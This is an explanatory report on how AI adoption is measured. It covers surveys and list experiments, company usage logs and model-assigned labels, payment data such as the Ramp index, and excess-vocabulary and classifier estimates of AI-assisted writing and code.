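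This method, called indirect questioning, relies on the idea that people will say things about their friends that they won't admit about themselves. To find out why the answers differed, the researchers showed the gap to a second group of students, who mostly pointed to shame and worries about seeming incompetent, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*. Imas concludes that the true rate of AI use is close to 90 percent but acknowledges that the researchers had no records to check this against.

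There are good reasons to doubt the 90 percent figure. KQED, a public broadcaster, notes that students may be overestimating their peers' use. The wording of the question could also produce a gap between what students report about themselves and about their peers. Imas describes asking students about "a representative friend". If 60 percent of students use AI, then a representative friend uses it, and every honest student should say so. The figure for peers could then reach 100 percent even if nobody hid their own use. The second group's explanations don't settle the matter, because those students were also guessing about other people's motives.

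A list experiment is a better test of concealment because it asks people only about themselves. Participants see several statements and say how many are true of them, without saying which. Only some participants' lists include the sensitive statement. If the average count is 0.14 higher on those lists, the statement must be true of about 14 percent of people, though nobody can tell which ones.

Sehgal and colleagues asked about 2,000 Prolific workers about their AI use both directly and through a list experiment. The list experiment put AI use at 14.2 percent, compared with 11.3 percent from the direct question, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If fear of exposure were the main reason for the gap between reports and chat logs, the list experiment should have closed much more of it, so this result is another reason to suspect forgetting.

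Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, got a different result. They used a list experiment and found that Vietnamese undergraduates concealed cheating with AI when asked about it directly. The results may differ because Sehgal and colleagues asked about using AI to "help complete" a study, which was sometimes allowed, while Nguyen and Goto asked about cheating. A worker whose employer bans chatbots is probably more like the Vietnamese students, and may also conceal AI use when asked directly.

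List experiments can miss concealment too. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that methods for getting honest answers sometimes confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive. Anonymity also does little to get people to report something they don't want to admit to themselves.

People who deny using AI may still arouse suspicion. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports an experiment on "money burning", in which participants could destroy other people's earnings. Participants treated people who said they had not used a language model more harshly than people who had verifiably not used one (odds ratio 1.19), presumably because they thought some of the denials were false.

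But when the penalty is modest or absent, many people will admit to more rule-breaking than an observer sees. In the Middlebury experiment, students with access to AI were also more likely to break the rules of the test that followed, for example by looking things up. The increase was 5.6 points according to the supervisors in the room and 9.6 points according to the students.

The closest thing to direct evidence of hidden use at work again comes from Prolific, where participants are paid for each study. Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 61 submissions in which workers had used ChatGPT although the instructions prohibited it. Researchers approved and paid for all 60 that reached a payment decision. These workers had little to gain from admitting their use, and the people paying them rarely noticed it. Office workers might behave similarly, but nobody has yet compared their answers with their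 chat logs in a workplace that bans AI.

There is even less evidence that people claim to use AI when they don't. Imas expects this where managers encourage AI, and suggests that workers there would report more use for themselves than for their colleagues. The prediction is sensible, but he offers no data. Almost no students in the Middlebury room without AI falsely claimed to have used it, but this doesn't contradict his prediction because they had no reason to pretend.

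### How changing attitudes can look like growing use

Suppose that 40 percent of workers use AI, that 85 percent of users say so, and that 5 percent of non-users also say yes. The survey will show

0.85 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37

or 37 percent. These values are invented but not far-fetched. The 85 percent is a little below the 92 percent from Middlebury, where nobody had to hide anything. The 5 percent is close to the 7 percent of apparent non-users who said yes in the survey of designers in the first section.

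The error is only 3 points because the mistakes partly cancel out. Of every 100 workers, six users say no and three non-users say yes, so nine give the wrong answer. The balance between these two kinds of mistakes can also shift when attitudes change. In every row of this table, 40 percent of workers use AI.

| Attitude at work | Users who say yes | Non-users who say yes | Survey result |
|---|---|---|---|
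| Managers forbid AI | 60% | 2% | 25% |
| Some people frown on it | 85% | 5% | 37% |
| Nobody minds | 95% | 5% | 41% |
| Managers want it | 95% | 15% | 47% |

If a workforce moved from the first row to the last over three years, reported AI use would almost double even though the number of actual users stayed the same. Fading stigma alone, from the first row to the third, would raise reported use by 16 points. Moving from the second row to the last would add 10 points, as much as the rise that the Real-Time Population Survey found among US workers between November 2024 and November 2025. Changing attitudes are unlikely to explain all of that rise, since false claims would have had to triple in a year, but the survey can't show how much of it reflects a real increase in use.

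Changing attitudes toward AI can also hide growth in its use. If true use rose from 40 to 50 percent while a new ban cut the share of users who admit it from 85 to 69 percent, the survey would show 37 percent both times, assuming 5 percent of nonusers always claimed to use AI.

Imas expects the shame around AI to be temporary, as it was with earlier technologies. If he is right, more users will admit to using AI each year, and surveys will tend to overstate growth until the stigma has gone. Correcting for this would require a new estimate, in each wave of a survey, of the share of users who admit to using AI, because the Middlebury figure for students with permission would not apply to employees of a bank that has just lifted a ban. A cheap partial solution would be to give a random subset of respondents a list experiment in every wave. If the gap between the list and the direct question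 narrowed while reported use rose, some of the rise would probably be due to users becoming more willing to admit their use.

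## What do AI companies' usage logs show?

Usage logs show what a company's customers ask its AI to do, in more detail than people could recall in a survey. They are a poor guide to how many workers use AI, what jobs they have, or how capable AI systems are. A log holds only the text people typed into one product and the replies they got, so analysts have to infer everything else.

### How a broken spreadsheet becomes a statistic

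Fixing software errors was the most common task on Claude.ai in November 2025, at 6 percent of conversations. This figure comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for. If the claims handler from the first section pasted a broken spreadsheet macro into Claude and asked it to find the mistake, her request could be counted in that 6 percent.

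Anthropic first has to sample her conversation. Until 2026, each report used conversations from a single week. For the week of 4 to 11 August 2025, Anthropic sampled one million conversations from free and Pro accounts, according to the news site The Decoder. Claude then reads each sampled conversation and answers set questions, including how complex the task was, how much Claude decided for itself, whether it succeeded, and whether the conversation was for work, coursework or personal use (Anthropic, 2026).

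Claude also matches the conversation to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues introduced this method in the first Economic Index paper, which covered more than four million conversations. O*NET has far too many tasks to compare one by one, so Anthropic's researchers arranged them in a three-level hierarchy (*Where can AI be used?*, 2026). The handler's request would probably fall under "modify existing software to correct errors".

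Anthropic's researchers never read her conversation. They see the final categories and the share of conversations in each. Readers could still identify people from very small categories, so Anthropic combines some of these with others before publishing. The published data cover more than 3,000 tasks, and the ten most common make up 24 percent of conversations.

O*NET lists fixing software as a task for computing occupations, so the handler's conversation counts towards those occupations. The published figure doesn't show that she works in insurance.

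For countries, Anthropic publishes a usage index:

Usage index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of working-age population

Denmark's index of 2.1 means that working-age Danes use Claude about twice as much as the average across countries. Like the OECD's relative penetration score, the index only compares countries with each other. It also depends on both how much people use AI and Claude's share of that use. If people in two countries use AI the same amount, but Claude handles 10 percent of that use in one and 5 percent in the other, the first country's index will be twice as high.

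Anthropic calculates the same index for US states and found that the gaps between them narrowed between August and November 2025. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when use per head is equal everywhere, fell from 0.37 to 0.32. Anthropic estimated that states could reach equal use in two to five years, but warned that this relied on a change over three months. Random error can also look like convergence, because if a small state's August figure was too high by chance, its November figure will probably be closer to the average even if nobody there changed their habits.

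### How the companies' studies differ

OpenAI and Microsoft have also used O*NET to sort conversations with their chatbots, but they counted and labelled them differently.

| Product | What counts as one item | What it is matched to | Labelling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude | A whole conversation | Detailed O*NET tasks | Claude |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | One message, read with the ten before it | 332 broader work activities | GPT-5 mini |
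| Microsoft's Copilot | A whole conversation | The same 332 activities | GPT-4o |

Someone who sends 13 messages to get one blog post right counts once in Anthropic's data and 13 times in OpenAI's.

Most ChatGPT conversations focus on everyday tasks, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a September 2025 summary of the company's first large study. The HBS AI Institute says the study used about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that more than 70 percent of messages were unrelated to work by mid-2025, up from 53 percent a year earlier.

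That 70 percent applies only to personal accounts. According to The Decoder, OpenAI excluded business and education accounts, traffic from other companies' software, logged-out users, people under 18, and anyone who had opted out of having their chats used for training. If business accounts sent a fifth as many messages as personal ones, all for work, the non-work share of the combined total would be 70/120, or 58 percent.

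OpenAI now publishes regular updates called Signals, which still cover only individual plans (OpenAI, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1 percent, and that coding help has fallen to 4.6 percent. On Claude.ai, computing tasks made up about a third of conversations in November 2025. The differences in dates and categories are too small to explain the gap. The two companies have different customers, and neither figure measures coding's share of all AI use.

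A use can also grow while its share falls. Writing's share of ChatGPT requests fell from 34 to 21 percent, but the number of writing requests rose, because total requests have grown since July 2024 by far more than the 62 percent needed to offset the smaller share.

In *Working with AI*, Microsoft researchers Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analysed 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot and recorded which work activities the AI assisted or performed. They used these activities to score how applicable AI was to each occupation.

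Microsoft also estimates AI diffusion by country, as the share of people who use AI. It starts with records of activity on its own products and adjusts them for differences in devices, internet access and population. Unlike Anthropic's index, the result is an adoption rate, which makes it easier to understand. But its accuracy depends on how well Microsoft can infer the behaviour of people who don't use its products, which would be hard in a country where most people use AI on their phones.

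In July 2026, Google released its own study of 15 million conversations in over 150 countries. *What Google's new AI study tells us* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the study. It covers only Google's products, so it still has a selection problem despite its size. Google has not published its task-level data, so outside economists couldn't include the study in the comparison that follows.

### Why a task does not reveal a job

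The St. Louis Fed economists compared chat data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft with workers' answers to the Real-Time Population Survey, which showed people the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they used AI for. The correlations between the four sources were all below 0.4. Voss (2026), in *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks*, gives the correlations with the survey as 0.34 for Anthropic, 0.11 for OpenAI and 0.10 for Microsoft.

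Much of the disagreement seems to come from matching chats to O*NET tasks. An O*NET task combines an activity with its purpose in a job, but a chat often shows only the activity. For example, O*NET treats a lawyer's editing of a contract as part of drafting legal documents, and a scientist's editing of a grant application as part of writing up research. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT messages were matched to "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations that include this task.

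Management, by contrast, is less common in the logs than in the survey. Voss reports that directing an organisation's operations accounted for 4.1 percent of AI uses in the survey but 0.0 percent in the OpenAI and Microsoft logs and 0.2 percent in Anthropic's. Managers' chats probably end up under other labels. Making decisions was the largest category of US work use of ChatGPT, at 21.6 percent (Rijo, 2026, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*).

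Even perfect labels would not give adoption rates. The St. Louis Fed economists write the number of chats about a task as

chats = share of work × adoption rate × chats per use

Suppose scheduling makes up 10 percent of all work, 20 percent of the workers who do it use AI for it, and each use takes one message. Suppose also that programming makes up 5 percent of all work, 40 percent of the workers who do it use AI for it, and each use takes six messages. Programming then produces six times as many messages as scheduling (0.05 × 0.40 × 6 = 0.12, against 0.10 × 0.20 × 1 = 0.02), although its adoption rate is twice as high.

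Voss goes too far in the headline by treating the survey as the truth. As the previous section showed, people are least accurate about what they use AI for. The survey also offered workers only the tasks that O*NET lists for their occupation, so a nurse who edits documents with ChatGPT may have had no editing task to select. The survey therefore probably misses some general activities like editing, although logs probably exaggerate them. In earlier rounds, the same survey asked about basic activities, and writing ranked first, as it did in OpenAI's data. Logs are therefore more trustworthy for describing activities than for assigning those activities to occupations.

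In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) raise a different objection: a platform's users don't resemble the workforce. Computing occupations account for 32 percent of conversations on Claude's consumer service and 52 percent of its business traffic, but 3.4 percent of US employment. Food preparation accounts for 8.8 percent of employment but 0.7 percent of conversations.

These percentages are based on the tasks in conversations, so the handler's macro would count as computing, but Yin and Ogut read them as showing who uses Claude. In Anthropic's survey, discussed below, managers are 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks are 4 percent of sessions. For computing, the shares of respondents and sessions are about the same. So Claude's users do differ a lot from the workforce, but part of the mismatch for other occupations comes from classifying conversations by task.

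Yin and Ogut's correction has a similar problem. When they replaced each occupation's share of conversations with its share of employment, the most exposed occupations changed from statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. The correction gives more weight to large occupations, and these last three are all very large. The new ranking may help identify where many workers could be affected, but it doesn't show that AI can do more of a cashier's job than a programmer's.

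### Labels that nobody can check by reading

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they have models label conversations so that no employee has to read customers' private messages. Using models also makes it possible to label millions of conversations, but it makes mistakes hard to find. Anthropic says that a badly worded question from researchers can lead its tool to put conversations into misleading categories. Its own staff rewrite their questions many times over several weeks.

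Small error rates matter most for rare uses. Suppose 1 percent of conversations are about legal advice, and the model labels 90 percent of them correctly but also gives that label to 2 percent of all other conversations. The formula in the first section gives a published share of 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99, or 2.9 percent. This is nearly three times the true share, even though the model labelled 98 percent of all conversations correctly.

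Changes between reports are also hard to interpret, because the products themselves change. On Claude.ai, computing tasks fell from 40 percent of conversations in March 2025 to 34 percent in November 2025. Meanwhile, Claude Code, a separate tool that writes and edits software with little supervision, became popular. Some programmers probably moved their work there, in which case the fall is weak evidence about how much people code with AI. ChatGPT's coding share may be low for a similar reason. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that Codex, the company's coding agent, produced 64 percent of the combined text that business customers received from Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026.

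Agents also make message counts a less reliable measure of AI use. According to Anthropic, the median chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. Measured by messages, a blogger who switched from chat to Claude Code would seem to have cut her AI use by more than 90 percent, even if she published just as much.

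Anthropic cited this shift towards agents when it changed its methods in 2026. It now samples continuously, labels the output of each conversation, and reports results for chat together with Cowork, its agent for office work. These changes are sensible, but each makes the results harder to compare with earlier reports.

Continuous sampling fixes a weakness of short samples, in which a seasonal peak can look like a trend. US tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April 2026 as on an average day in May, so data from the week of the tax deadline alone could have been misleading. Use also varies within the week, with personal use rising from about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. Tax questions dropped sharply on 16 April, just after the US deadline, and recipe requests peak at 6 p.m., which provides some reassurance that the conversation labels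 are largely right.

Occupations' rankings in Anthropic's data shift over longer periods. Yin and Ogut found a correlation of 0.85 between the rankings in the first and fifth releases, 14 months apart, but 42 percent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking. A list of the most exposed quarter of jobs would therefore differ noticeably depending on the release used.

### Can outsiders check the companies' figures?

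Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, complains that no independent source can corroborate the companies' reports. She and Shayne Longpre lead the AI Observatory, a project to provide such a source, which Guo describes in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. The Observatory combined seven existing datasets of conversations that people had agreed to share. Together, the datasets contain 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 users and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, from 2023 to 2025.

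Anthropic's method set aside 48 percent of the Observatory's conversations as unrelated to work. This suits an index of economic activity, but it leaves out about half of the ways people used AI in that data. A task that makes up 6 percent of the work conversations would make up only about 3 percent of all conversations. Anthropic's more recent figures for personal use, between 35 and 50 percent depending on the day, suggest that the Observatory's result is plausible.

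The Observatory isn't a representative sample either. Volunteers may leave out conversations that embarrass them, and Anthropic points out that public datasets contain more casual use than its own traffic. The data also end in 2025, before much of the growth in agents. They are more useful as a test of the companies' methods than as an alternative estimate of how people use AI.

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* is a larger independent source that covers only ChatGPT. It uses a panel of 73,852 people in the US who shared their conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. It analysed 3.4 million conversations and found that health was the most common subject, at one in ten. Sorting the panel's conversations into OpenAI's categories could provide a direct check on OpenAI's results. Large differences would then have to come from who joined the panel or which accounts OpenAI excluded.

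In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review their results for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse Claude, but it couldn't block findings for being inconvenient. It altered or removed less than 5 percent of the categories in each study, mainly to avoid revealing how people got around its safeguards.

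The pilot made the choice of questions more independent, but the outside researchers couldn't independently check the answers because they never saw the conversations. They had to rely on Claude's labels, as Anthropic's own staff do. They also couldn't keep rewording their questions, because each new dataset needed a privacy review, so they tried out their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's data.

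For a better check, researchers could ask a sample of users for permission to read their conversations and label them by hand. They could then estimate the error rate for each category and correct the published shares.

### Do workers think AI can do more than the logs show?

Workers report that AI can do more of their tasks than Anthropic's logs show it doing, and the two measures rise together across occupations. Anthropic launched the survey behind these findings in April 2026 and linked about 9,700 people's answers to a sample of their Claude sessions from mid-May to early June. The sample included up to 20 sessions per person and excluded anyone with fewer than five.

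Survey respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own by choosing one of five bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all". For each occupation, Anthropic averaged the midpoints of the chosen bands to get reported exposure, then compared it with observed exposure in Claude's logs. Reported exposure was higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure.

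This order is likely even if every answer is honest. A worker may know that AI could do a task but prefer to do it herself. Or she may use ChatGPT for it, which Claude's logs don't record. Anthropic also suggests that the survey reached people who use AI more than others in their occupation. Labelling probably contributes too, since a manager who uses Claude to edit a report may raise the observed exposure of editors instead of managers.

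The midpoints could widen the gap in occupations where AI does little. If the bands are equally wide, "almost none" covers 0 to 20 percent and counts as 10 percent. Roofers who all think AI can do none of their work would then have a reported exposure of 10 percent.

The ranking is more useful than the level, because these problems are unlikely to make two different measures rise together. But it shouldn't be taken as precise, because Anthropic merged small occupations with others of similar exposure to protect privacy. Merging averages out some of the disagreement between the measures, so the link looks closer than it would for single occupations.

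The survey's respondents differed greatly from the US workforce. Only 12 percent were women, and about 30 percent worked in computing, compared with 4 percent of US workers. Among people in similar occupations, the share of Claude sessions in which the user handed over a task with little further input was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men. If half the sample had been women, and the additional women had behaved like those surveyed, the overall share would have been about 3 points lower (0.38 × 7.3).

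People with at least 15 years of work experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 points lower than people in their first year did. Experienced workers may understand parts of the job that newcomers overlook, or newcomers may have easier tasks. People who delegated more to Claude gave higher estimates. Delegating may teach people what AI can do, but people who already believe in AI are also more likely to delegate, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

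About six in ten respondents chose a higher band for the following year. The expected increase was roughly the same in occupations with high and low exposure, so these expectations could reflect a general belief in progress more than knowledge of what AI will soon do in a particular job.

### What do logs say about the capability of AI?

Claude rates its own success in the sampled conversations. Anthropic reports that Claude generally succeeds by this measure, but less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Tests of AI systems also find lower success rates on longer tasks, which is some evidence that the ratings reflect actual success. Anthropic has found higher success rates among people who have used Claude for longer.

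Claude bases these ratings only on the conversation, so they can't show whether a contract later held up in court or whether the handler's macro crashed again the next morning. Users who get a bad answer may also leave without complaining, and a model will rate a fluent reply with a hidden mistake as a success if it would have made the same mistake.

The bigger problem is task selection. People bring Claude work they expect it to do well, and their expectations change when the model changes. In this invented example, all tasks are either easy or hard.

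| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Share of tasks that are hard | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 90% | 30% | 20% | 78% |
| Older model, after users learn its limits | 90% | 30% | 5% | 87% |
| Newer model, after users become ambitious | 95% | 50% | 50% | 72.5% |

The newer model is better at both kinds of task but has the lowest overall success rate. The rate is highest for the older model after users stop giving it tasks it can't do. Long-standing users may therefore succeed more often because they write better instructions, because they choose more suitable tasks, or because people who kept failing gave up on Claude.

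Logs also combine data from different models. Opus, Anthropic's more capable range at the time of the 2026 survey, served 54 percent of Claude Code sessions but only 10 percent of chat and Cowork conversations. A change in average success could come from customers switching models.

Direct tests avoid most of this by giving every system the same tasks. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses freelance projects that clients had paid for. Judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the human professional's. At first, the best system met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Users' choice of tasks can't explain that rise, because the projects were chosen in advance.

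Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on its own staff's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 82 percent when graded by hand against that standard. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

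Fable 5.2 can score 82 percent and still meet the standard on none of the tasks because the average gives credit for partly good work. Much of that work would probably appear as successful in a usage log, since a user can take a draft that is four-fifths right and finish it. In the Stanford group's study of Claude conversations, people set the direction in nearly three quarters of cases and usually adapted what Claude gave them. Logs reflect this human help, whereas these two tests measure what the AI can deliver without it.

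Fixed tests also have selection problems. A freelance project comes with a written brief and a clear product, which many office tasks lack, and Epoch's research is unusual work. Companies could combine the strengths of logs and fixed tests by giving each new model the same random sample of old requests, taken from their logs with users' permission. Human experts could grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Because the requests would stay the same, a rise in the success rate could not come from a change in what people asked.

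## Can payments, code and published text reveal AI use?

Receipts, published writing and software code carry traces of AI use that don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty, and unlike chat logs, they aren't tied to one AI company's product. They are good evidence that AI use has grown, but they can't give a national adoption rate because each source covers an unusual group, such as the customers of one financial company or people who write biomedical papers.

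### What a receipt shows

The best-known measure based on payments is the Ramp AI Index. Ramp sells corporate cards and bill-payment software to more than 85,000 American businesses. It uses models to read the merchant names and line items on these businesses' receipts and invoices, and counts a firm as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product or service. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* reports a rate of 44.8 percent for October 2025, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reports 56.8 percent for October 2026.

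The insurance company from the first section would count as an AI user from the month it paid for its ChatGPT licences, even though its claims handler had never opened the program. If she had instead used a free account or paid for one herself, the company wouldn't count. Ramp therefore thinks its figure is too low. The figure also misses AI bundled with other software. Only 4.3 percent of Ramp's customers paid Google for AI in December 2025, but many more could use its Gemini model at no extra charge through their office software.

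Ramp has a commercial interest in the subject, since it also sells a tool for tracking what companies spend on AI. Others can check some of its claims because it publishes its method and lets them download the figures by industry and firm size.

### Why Ramp's rate is twice the Census Bureau's

The Census Bureau's survey put adoption at 25.0 percent in late October 2026, less than half of Ramp's rate. Ramp had long blamed such gaps on the Bureau's old question, but a large gap remained after the Bureau changed the wording. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) compared the company's 50.4 percent adoption rate for March with a government estimate of 18.9 percent.

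Firm size doesn't explain the gap either. Among small businesses on Ramp, 50.0 percent paid for AI in September 2026, while about 23 percent of firms with fewer than 50 workers reported using it in the Census survey. The two sources define size differently, but the difference is too small to double the rate.

The most likely explanation is that businesses that choose Ramp are also more likely to adopt AI. Ramp (2025) called this a fair criticism when it launched the index, and has since described its customers as faster-growing and more "tech-forward" than the average firm. However, software startups make up less than a tenth of its customers.

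A bank's records support this explanation. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) searched the transactions of 4.6 million small firms for payments to more than 500 AI tools. By the end of 2025, 17.7 percent of all the firms and 26.1 percent of those with employees had ever paid for one. Ramp's rate that December was 46.6 percent, even though Ramp counted only firms that paid that month. The bank may miss subscriptions that firms put on another company's card, but it seems very unlikely to miss most subscriptions this way.

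The limits of the sample are easily lost when others cite the index. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) cites it as showing that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026, but the data series behind that figure is labelled as covering Ramp businesses only.

### Can payments track change?

Ramp's rate rose from 45.0 percent in November 2025 to 56.8 percent in October 2026. Over almost the same period, the Census rate rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent. Ramp's rate rose more in percentage points (11.8 against 7.3), but the Census rate rose more relative to its starting level (42 percent against 26 percent).

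New customers can also change the rate. The index covered just over 30,000 businesses at its launch in April 2025, and Ramp doesn't mention following a fixed group when it describes its method. Suppose that 30,000 old customers stay at 50 percent while 55,000 new ones join, of whom 60 percent pay for AI. The overall rate rises to 56.5 percent even though no firm has changed its behaviour. If the newcomers are more typical businesses, and so less likely to pay for AI than the early customers, the index understates growth instead.

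Comparisons between AI companies are more sensitive to changes in method than the overall rate is. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that 34.4 percent of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic in April 2026 and 32.3 percent paid OpenAI. Ramp then improved its tracking of vendors. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* put OpenAI at 39.5 percent after a fall of 0.1 points, and Anthropic at 41 percent after a rise of 2.5. These figures imply that OpenAI was at 39.6 percent the month before and Anthropic at 38.5. If that month was April, as Ramp's usual schedule suggests, OpenAI was still ahead in the month for which Axios reported an Anthropic lead. The overall rate for September 2025, by contrast, is about 44 percent in both the old and the new figures.

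Payments measure how intensively firms use AI, which a yes-or-no survey does not. In October 2026 the median firm that paid for AI spent $16.32 per employee per month, while the median among the top 1 percent was about $10,200. Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from this group.

Recent spending figures can be revised, though. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that spending per employee in the top 1 percent fell from $7,976 in July 2026 to $7,205 in August, and listed falling prices and summer holidays among the reasons. It also warned that late transactions could change the result. This seems to have happened, because the index now gives $8,568 for August. Unless July's figure has also been revised upward, spending rose in August.

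Spending can also be a poor measure of growth in AI use because prices change. Between late September and late October 2026, businesses using Ramp's tracking tool bought 37 percent more tokens but spent only 9 percent more on them, so a measure based on spending would have missed most of that month's growth.

### How common words reveal AI editing

If past trends predict that a word will appear in 2 percent of documents and it appears in 12 percent, AI was used to write or edit at least 10 percent of them, provided nothing else made the word popular. Epidemiologists estimate a pandemic's death toll in much the same way, by comparing the number of deaths with the number expected without the pandemic.

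Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues introduced this method for biomedical abstracts in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024). They found 379 words that had become unusually common, including "delves" and "potential". Their published estimate was that at least 14 percent of abstracts in 2024 were written or edited with AI. The true share could be higher, because AI can edit an abstract without adding any of these words.

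Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found a way to get closer to the true share. They start from

q = (1 − β) × p + β × a

where q is the share of documents that contain a word, β is the share written with AI's help, p is the share of unaided documents that contain the word, and a is the share of AI-assisted documents that do. Nobody can observe a, but it cannot exceed 1, so

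β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts, compared with an expected 33 percent without AI. The 17-point gap is a simple minimum estimate of the share of abstracts written with AI help. But this method can only detect AI use in the 67 percent of abstracts that would not have contained "these" anyway, so a better minimum is 17/67, or about 25 percent.

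Searching for a single word still misses most AI editing, so Holzwarth and colleagues counted how many of 1.2 million open-access papers contained at least one word from a large set. Almost every AI-assisted paper should contain one of these words, which makes the minimum share of AI-assisted papers a reasonable estimate of the actual share.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
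| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The 89 percent includes papers in which AI polished only one paragraph, so it doesn't mean that AI wrote most of the biomedical literature. Longer texts offer more opportunities for such edits. In passages of equal length, the December figure was 68 percent for discussion sections and 32 percent for methods sections. Word counts also can't detect authors who used AI to analyse data or find references but wrote every sentence themselves.

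The result fits what researchers say about their own AI use. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which more than 70 percent of respondents said they used AI for help with writing in mid-2025.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, studied writing outside science, using data up to September 2024. They attributed to AI about 18 percent of the text in consumers' financial complaints, up to 24 percent in corporate press releases, nearly 14 percent in United Nations press releases and just under 10 percent in small firms' job adverts. These are shares of text, so they can't be compared directly with shares of papers. If AI rewrote half of every press release, the share of text written by AI would be 50 percent, but the share of press releases containing AI text would be 100 percent.

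### Why the method gets worse with time

Liang and colleagues found that growth had levelled off by 2024, and suggested that either adoption was reaching its limit or newer models were harder to detect. Harder detection probably explains at least part of the plateau. The estimated share of biomedical abstracts showing AI use rose by 22 points between 2024 and 2025, and surveys of US workers also show AI use growing after the supposed plateau. The trend may have been different in complaints and press releases, but a general limit on adoption looks unlikely.

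Detection weakens as the vocabulary of AI models changes. Some estimates are made by generating sample texts with a particular model and measuring which words it uses unusually often, so the results depend heavily on the choice of model and prompt. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two studies that applied this method to computer science abstracts from early 2024. One estimated that AI had affected 35 percent of the abstracts, and the other estimated 18 percent.

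Holzwarth and colleagues estimate what unaided authors would have written by extending the trend from 2018 to 2022 in a straight line. But people who read a lot of AI text may start to copy it, while others avoid words like "delves" so that nobody suspects them of using AI. Either habit changes how people write without AI's help and makes the estimate less accurate.

Small changes in that line can shift the estimate a lot because so many unaided papers contain a marker word. In 2025, 95 percent of full papers contained at least one of the words that the researchers used to compare countries. If the expected share without AI is 84 percent, the formula gives 0.11/0.16, or 69 percent. If exposure to AI had led unaided authors to use these words in 90 percent of papers, the same data would give 0.05/0.10, or 50 percent. The team's validation simulation recovered the true share to within 2 percentage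 points, but it held human vocabulary constant, so it didn't test this risk.

### How researchers recognise AI-written code

Researchers train software to find subtle patterns in AI-written code, because it has no telltale word like "delves" that a reader would notice. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues collected human-written functions (short blocks of code that each do one job) in the programming language Python, mostly from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. One AI model described in English what each function did, and a second wrote a new function from the description. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the human and AI versions apart.

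In the final version, published in *Science* in January 2026, Daniotti et al. (2026) applied the classifier to more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. On test data, the classifier caught about 95 percent of AI-written functions on average. Given one function written by AI and one by a human, it would rate the first as more likely to be AI-written about 96 percent of the time. It was somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and from real conversations with AI.

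The researchers corrected for the classifier's mistakes with the same formula that the first section used for surveys, so their estimate would be wrong if the error rates had changed since the tests. Suppose the classifier catches 95 percent of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 10 percent of human-written ones (the 10 percent is invented for illustration). If AI wrote 29 percent of functions, the classifier would flag 34.7 percent. But if human coding style had changed so that the classifier wrongly flagged 15 percent, the same 34.7 percent would imply a true share of only about 25 percent.

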